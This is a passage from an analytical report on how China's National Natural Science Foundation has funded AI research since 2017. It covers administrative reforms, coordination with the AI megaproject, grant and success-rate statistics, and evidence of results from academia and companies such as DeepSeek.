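Also in March 2023, China's leadership announced a wider reform of science administration. MOST was to withdraw from the detailed management of research projects, and other bodies took charge of parts of the National Key R&D Programme. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for example, now leads seven programmes within it, including those on intelligent robots and advanced computing, according to its *工业和信息化部关于发布国家重点研发计划“工业软件”等7个重点专项2025年度项目申报指南的通知* (2025).

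NSFC leads some of these programmes too, which makes it responsible for part of a scheme that the 2017 plan listed separately from the foundation's own fund. It set out how it would run them in *国家自然科学基金委员会主责国家重点研发计划重点专项管理实施细则（试行）* (2025), rules issued in January 2025:

1. NSFC proposes a programme, and MOST decides whether to approve its detailed plan.
2. NSFC writes a yearly guide with the number of projects, the estimated state funding and any matching funds. Each project should normally have measurable targets.
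3. A specialised agency organises the reviews and monitors the projects on NSFC's behalf.
4. NSFC gives final approval to the projects and answers for the programme's overall performance.

This is much closer to the megaproject than to NSFC's ordinary grants. Researchers keep some freedom, because NSFC bars the writers of its guides from dictating a project's technical approach, openly or indirectly. The rules apply to all the key R&D programmes that NSFC leads and do not mention the AI megaproject.

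It is unclear who leads the AI megaproject today. In 2021, MOST directed applicants' questions to its High Technology Research and Development Centre. The 2023 reform transferred that centre to NSFC, so some of the megaproject's administrative work may have moved with it. That would not put NSFC in charge of choosing the tasks or setting the budget, because the lead body normally does both.

The industry ministry is another possible leader, given its new programmes. It also runs a separate major project on intelligent manufacturing and robots, for which it published *智能制造系统和机器人国家科技重大专项2025年度项目（第二批）申报指南* (2025). Its role there does not show that it took over the AI megaproject.

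### Evidence of coordination in practice

The formal rules on coordination are now fairly detailed. NSFC must plan its key R&D programmes alongside its own grants and avoid funding the same work twice. Before publishing a guide, its staff check the draft for duplication in the national research management system and revise it if necessary. Researchers also face joint limits on applications across state programmes. These rules apply to the programmes NSFC leads, and they do not show how often the checks have prevented duplication.

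The megaproject's rules were looser about NSFC grants. In 2021, MOST limited how many projects a researcher could hold across the megaprojects, the National Key R&D Programme and an older group of major projects, but it did not count NSFC grants towards the total. The limit therefore allowed a scientist to lead a megaproject task and hold an NSFC grant on the same subject.

Such overlap can be useful, since a small grant can test an idea that a larger project then develops. But MOST did not build this sequence into the megaproject. In the four known guides, it neither mentioned NSFC nor told teams to use results from NSFC grants.

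NSFC's 2020 call on AI theory for complex systems emphasised existing scientific knowledge and the stability of systems. The next year, MOST set a megaproject task on complex dynamic systems that included both ideas. MOST is unlikely to have based the task on findings from NSFC's projects, which would have had little more than a year to produce results by then. The overlap may instead have arisen because the two bodies consulted each other or listened to the same researchers.

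Some people advised both sides. Gao Wen had roles at NSFC and on the plan's advisory committee, so the two bodies could share ideas through him. They may also share reviewers. Under its 2025 rules, NSFC generally has to draw reviewers for its key R&D programmes from a national pool of experts, but it is not known how many of them have also judged megaproject bids.

The new programmes may provide better evidence on the use of results. MOST and NSFC have three years after a project passes its final evaluation to check whether anyone has used its results.

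## What the funding produced

NSFC's AI grants have grown considerably since 2018, but competition for them has grown faster. The scientific results of this funding are much harder to establish. The foundation's own staff compiled most of the available statistics, and there is no known public evaluation of its AI programmes as a whole. In late 2024 NSFC wrote that Chinese basic AI research still lacked major original results, and the best-known Chinese advances since then have come from companies.

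### More grants and more competition

*Data and Research Hotspot Analyses* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest series of figures. It compares NSFC's AI applications and grants in 2024 with those in 2018, the first year of the F06 code.

| | 2024 as a multiple of 2018 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2.06 | 12.8% |
| Grants awarded | 1.46 | 6.5% |
| Money awarded | 1.55 | 7.6% |

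The share of applications that NSFC funded fell by about 29% between 2018 and 2024, whatever the starting rate was. For example, if NSFC had funded 20 of 100 applications in 2018, it would have funded about 29 of 206 in 2024, and the success rate would have dropped from 20% to 14%. The average grant grew by about 6% before inflation, or 1% a year.

The paper's English wording is ambiguous: applications were "2.06 times higher", which could literally mean 3.06 times as many. The table uses the likelier reading, 2.06 times as many. Under the literal reading, the success rate fell by about 20% and the average grant grew by about 4%.

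The choice of end year also matters. Applications in the main spring round, across all of NSFC's fields, rose by 26.36% in 2024 after rising only 3.38% in 2023, according to Yang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *2024年度国家自然科学基金项目申请集中接收与受理情况分析*. If AI applications rose at the same rate in 2024, about two-fifths of their growth since 2018 came in that year. The success rate may therefore have fallen much more suddenly than the six-year comparison suggests.

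The rush of applicants also extended beyond AI. Yang and colleagues counted 384,564 applications to the whole foundation in the 2024 round, about 1.9 times the 2017 total. AI applications grew only a little faster.

AI's share of the money probably rose. Li Menghan (2026) reported in *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding* that the foundation gave 37.07 billion yuan to 58,800 projects in all fields in 2025. That is 24% more than in 2017, or 45% more if the 2025 figure leaves out indirect costs. AI funding grew by 55% in a shorter period. This is the best statistical evidence that NSFC strengthened its support for AI, as the State Council had asked. It does not show that the 2017 plan was the reason, since a funder that gives more money to busier fields would have produced a similar result.

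F06 is also an imperfect measure of AI research. *Review on the Applications and Grants* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) notes that NSFC substantially reorganised its codes in 2020, so some of the change since 2018 could come from topics moving between codes. Some AI research has never been in F06. In its 2024 special programme on data science and AI, for example, NSFC accepted proposals under either F06 or the code for computer science. A hospital team using AI to read scans might apply under medicine.

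### Who did the counting

Nine people wrote the 2018–2024 study, and all of them have worked for NSFC or been on loan to it. *Acceptance and Funding Status of Artificial Intelligence Discipline Projects* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same nine people, lists three of them as permanent staff, two as temporary programme directors and four as on loan from elsewhere. Wu Guozheng, who co-wrote both studies, directed the division responsible for AI and was one of the NSFC officials behind the 2018 forum paper.

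The other reviews of F06 have similar authors. Wu and his colleagues wrote the review for 2023, *2023年度人工智能领域国家自然科学基金项目申请与资助情况综述* (2024). *2018~2023年国家自然科学基金人工智能学科人才项目申请及资助综述* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which reviews grants to individual scientists, has eight authors, all of whom gave NSFC's division as an address.

These people had direct access to the records, which is a good reason to trust the counts but a weaker reason to trust their judgements of how useful the grants were.

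### Who received the grants

Xie and colleagues found that the teams working on AI grants were getting younger, which may partly reflect the foundation's choices about what to fund. The best detailed figures cover the whole information sciences department, which includes electronics, computing and automation as well as AI. Department staff Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) published them in *2021年度信息科学部基金项目评审工作综述*.

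| Open competition, information sciences | Applications, 2020 | Applications, 2021 | Grants, 2020 | Grants, 2021 | Success rate, 2020 | Success rate, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Programme | 12,348 | 11,652 | 2,064 | 2,070 | 16.7% | 17.8% |
| Young scientists | 9,559 | 10,366 | 2,152 | 2,515 | 22.5% | 24.3% |
| Less developed regions | 1,577 | 1,641 | 248 | 248 | 15.7% | 15.1% |

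The department awarded 363 more young-scientist grants in 2021 than in 2020, but only six more General Programme grants. Young scientists' share of the grants in these three categories rose from 48% to 52%. A change like this lowers the average age of grant holders even if the average age of researchers in the field stays the same.

The average General Programme grant in the department was 580,600 yuan in 2021, slightly less than in 2017. The top awards for individuals were much harder to get. The grant for excellent young scientists went to 90 of 897 applicants, and the more senior grant for distinguished young scientists went to 43 of 547.

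The department also tried to spread its money more widely. Reviewers were to favour women and researchers in remote areas when proposals were otherwise equal. The department also proposed 34 one-year grants, a small number compared with the 4,833 in the table, for applicants at remote or weaker institutions who had repeatedly reached the final panel without success.

### How much of the work was exploratory?

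The State Council had asked NSFC for more free exploration and more cross-disciplinary research. In 2021, applicants in the three open categories had to say which of four kinds of scientific question their proposal addressed. Wen and colleagues reported the results for the department's 23,659 applications:

- 47.3% started from a practical need or a technical bottleneck.
- 38.1% took a new approach to a problem at the research frontier.
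- 10.6% crossed disciplines.
- 4.0% were original exploration.

These applicants had all chosen their own topics, so their work was free exploration in the plan's sense. But nearly half presented it as a response to a need, and very few as highly original. The labels are a rough guide, because applicants could pick only one and may have chosen what they thought reviewers would like. The labels also describe applications, and the mix among funded projects could be different.

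NSFC had a way to rescue the "non-consensus" ideas that the State Council wanted to support. If most of the specialists who reviewed a proposal by post rejected it, two or more members of the final panel could jointly ask for it to be reconsidered. The proposal then needed two-thirds of the votes in a secret ballot, which is hard to get for an idea that has already divided experts. Wen and colleagues do not report how many proposals succeeded this way.

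The separate scheme for original research was small. By July 2021 the department had received 38 outlines for the year, all recommended by experts, and it funded five projects.

### Results that NSFC credits to its grants

In spring 2025, the website of the NSFC's information sciences department publicised grant holders' advances in the safety of large language models, flight control for aerial robots and a large model for hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light than an ordinary photograph. Funded researchers were therefore producing work in the plan's priority areas, but the list can't be used to judge the quality of the typical grant because a funder chooses its successes to publicise.

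Formal evaluation has been limited. In October 2021 the department assessed 14 completed projects from its scheme for original research, judging how pioneering and transformative the results were and whether the work could continue. The 2020 call on AI for complex systems belonged to this scheme, so some of its projects may have been among the 14, but Wen and colleagues don't report the projects' topics or the verdicts. The State Council also promised reviews of the 2017 plan, but none is known to be public.

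It is still early to assess the results of the largest programmes. The first exploratory projects on explainable and generalizable AI were due to finish at the end of 2025. The first key projects, and all those in the 2024 special programme, run until the end of 2026.

Counting the papers that acknowledge NSFC would not show how much its funding produced. Chinese scientists often list several grants on a paper, and each funder can count the whole paper as its own. A professor with a 600,000-yuan NSFC grant and a share of a 20-million-yuan megaproject might acknowledge both, even if the megaproject paid for nearly all the computing. NSFC also chooses the applicants whom reviewers rate highest, and many of them would have published good work without the grant.

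A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The foundation already has the records for this, because its panels must discuss in detail at least 30% more proposals than they plan to fund. For 2021, that implies roughly 600 near misses in the information sciences General Programme alone. If the winners later did clearly better work than those who narrowly lost, the grants would probably be part of the reason. No such study of NSFC's AI grants is known.

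### The foundation's verdict in 2024

NSFC gave its bluntest assessment in November 2024, in the opening paragraph of the call announcing the special programme. It wrote that China's basic AI research on the whole lacked major original results and had not yet formed an internationally competitive body of methods. It also cited scarce high-quality data, expensive training, poor evaluation and too little work on disruptive technology.

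The first complaint is almost identical to the State Council's in 2017. The plan had called for "major breakthroughs" in basic theory by 2025, but about a year before that deadline, the state's main funder of basic research did not think the field as a whole had made them.

This assessment was not independent. The department had to justify new spending in its call for proposals, which was a reason to dwell on weaknesses, but it had also funded the field for years, which was a reason to be generous. The assessment covers all Chinese basic research in AI, regardless of who funded it.

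A year later, Xie and colleagues were much more positive, concluding that NSFC-funded research reflected the field's most active topics, had a "leading effect" and contributed significantly to academic development. The two judgements are compatible, since grants can train researchers and produce many useful papers without leading to a major new theory.

The claim that the foundation led the field is harder to accept. Funded topics may match popular ones because researchers apply to work on what is already popular. Some evidence does support the foundation. A 2025 analysis by an office of the UN Industrial Development Organization and the company Dongbi Data placed explainable AI among the directions that emerged in 2024 and 2025, according to Zhao (2025), in *报告解码近十年AI科研演进与产业脉动*. NSFC had launched a programme on it in 2022. But explainability was already a familiar concern by then, so at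 most NSFC was early in funding it heavily.

### Many papers, less influence

Outside assessments from 2025 broadly support the foundation's verdict. The International Finance Forum, a Beijing-based think tank, found that mainland China had published 769,000 AI papers, more than anywhere else, and its output had grown by 696% in ten years. In the forum's *全球人工智能竞争力指数洞察报告* (2025), however, the six countries that ranked highest for the influence of their papers were Switzerland, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, the United States and Australia.

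The forum measured influence by average citations and journal rankings. Averages favour small countries with a few strong universities over large countries with many ordinary ones, so China could have more excellent papers than Switzerland and still rank lower. Journal rankings are also a poor measure of AI research, because researchers in the field publish much of their best work at conferences.

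The UN office and Dongbi Data looked at a much smaller set of 96,961 papers from 2015 to 2024. Zhao reported that they credited the United States with an "absolute advantage" in basic theory and technical innovation, including machine learning. Neither analysis separates NSFC-funded papers from the rest.

### The evidence from companies

The best evidence that China has progressed since 2024 comes from industry. Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide by January 2026, according to *中国AI发展趋势前瞻* (2026), an article in a Guiyang newspaper. That month DeepSeek published two research papers co-authored by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, said DeepSeek marked a breakthrough in China's technical approach, with a shift towards lighter models, cleverer designs and lower prices.

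China has also exceeded the plan's targets for industry. According to the same article, the core AI industry was on course to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the target for that year and more than the 2030 target. Even if the definition of the core industry has widened since 2017, progress in industry looks much clearer than progress in AI theory.

Downloads and sales are weak evidence of progress in theory, though, because a model can be popular for being free and working well. DeepSeek's designs are stronger evidence of originality, since they changed how large models are built. Whether they count as a "major breakthrough" in basic theory depends on what the term means, and the State Council never defined it.

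These advances came from company laboratories, and there is no direct evidence that NSFC grants paid for them. The foundation may still have helped indirectly. University groups with NSFC grants train students whom AI companies later hire, and they publish methods that anyone can use. Measuring this would require finding out which laboratories trained the researchers who wrote the companies' main papers, and who funded those laboratories at the time.

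In March 2025 the NSFC website reported that Lu Jianhua, a deputy director of the foundation, had led a visit to study DeepSeek's work on large models. The visit shows that the foundation was interested in the company's research, but it is not evidence that NSFC had funded that work.
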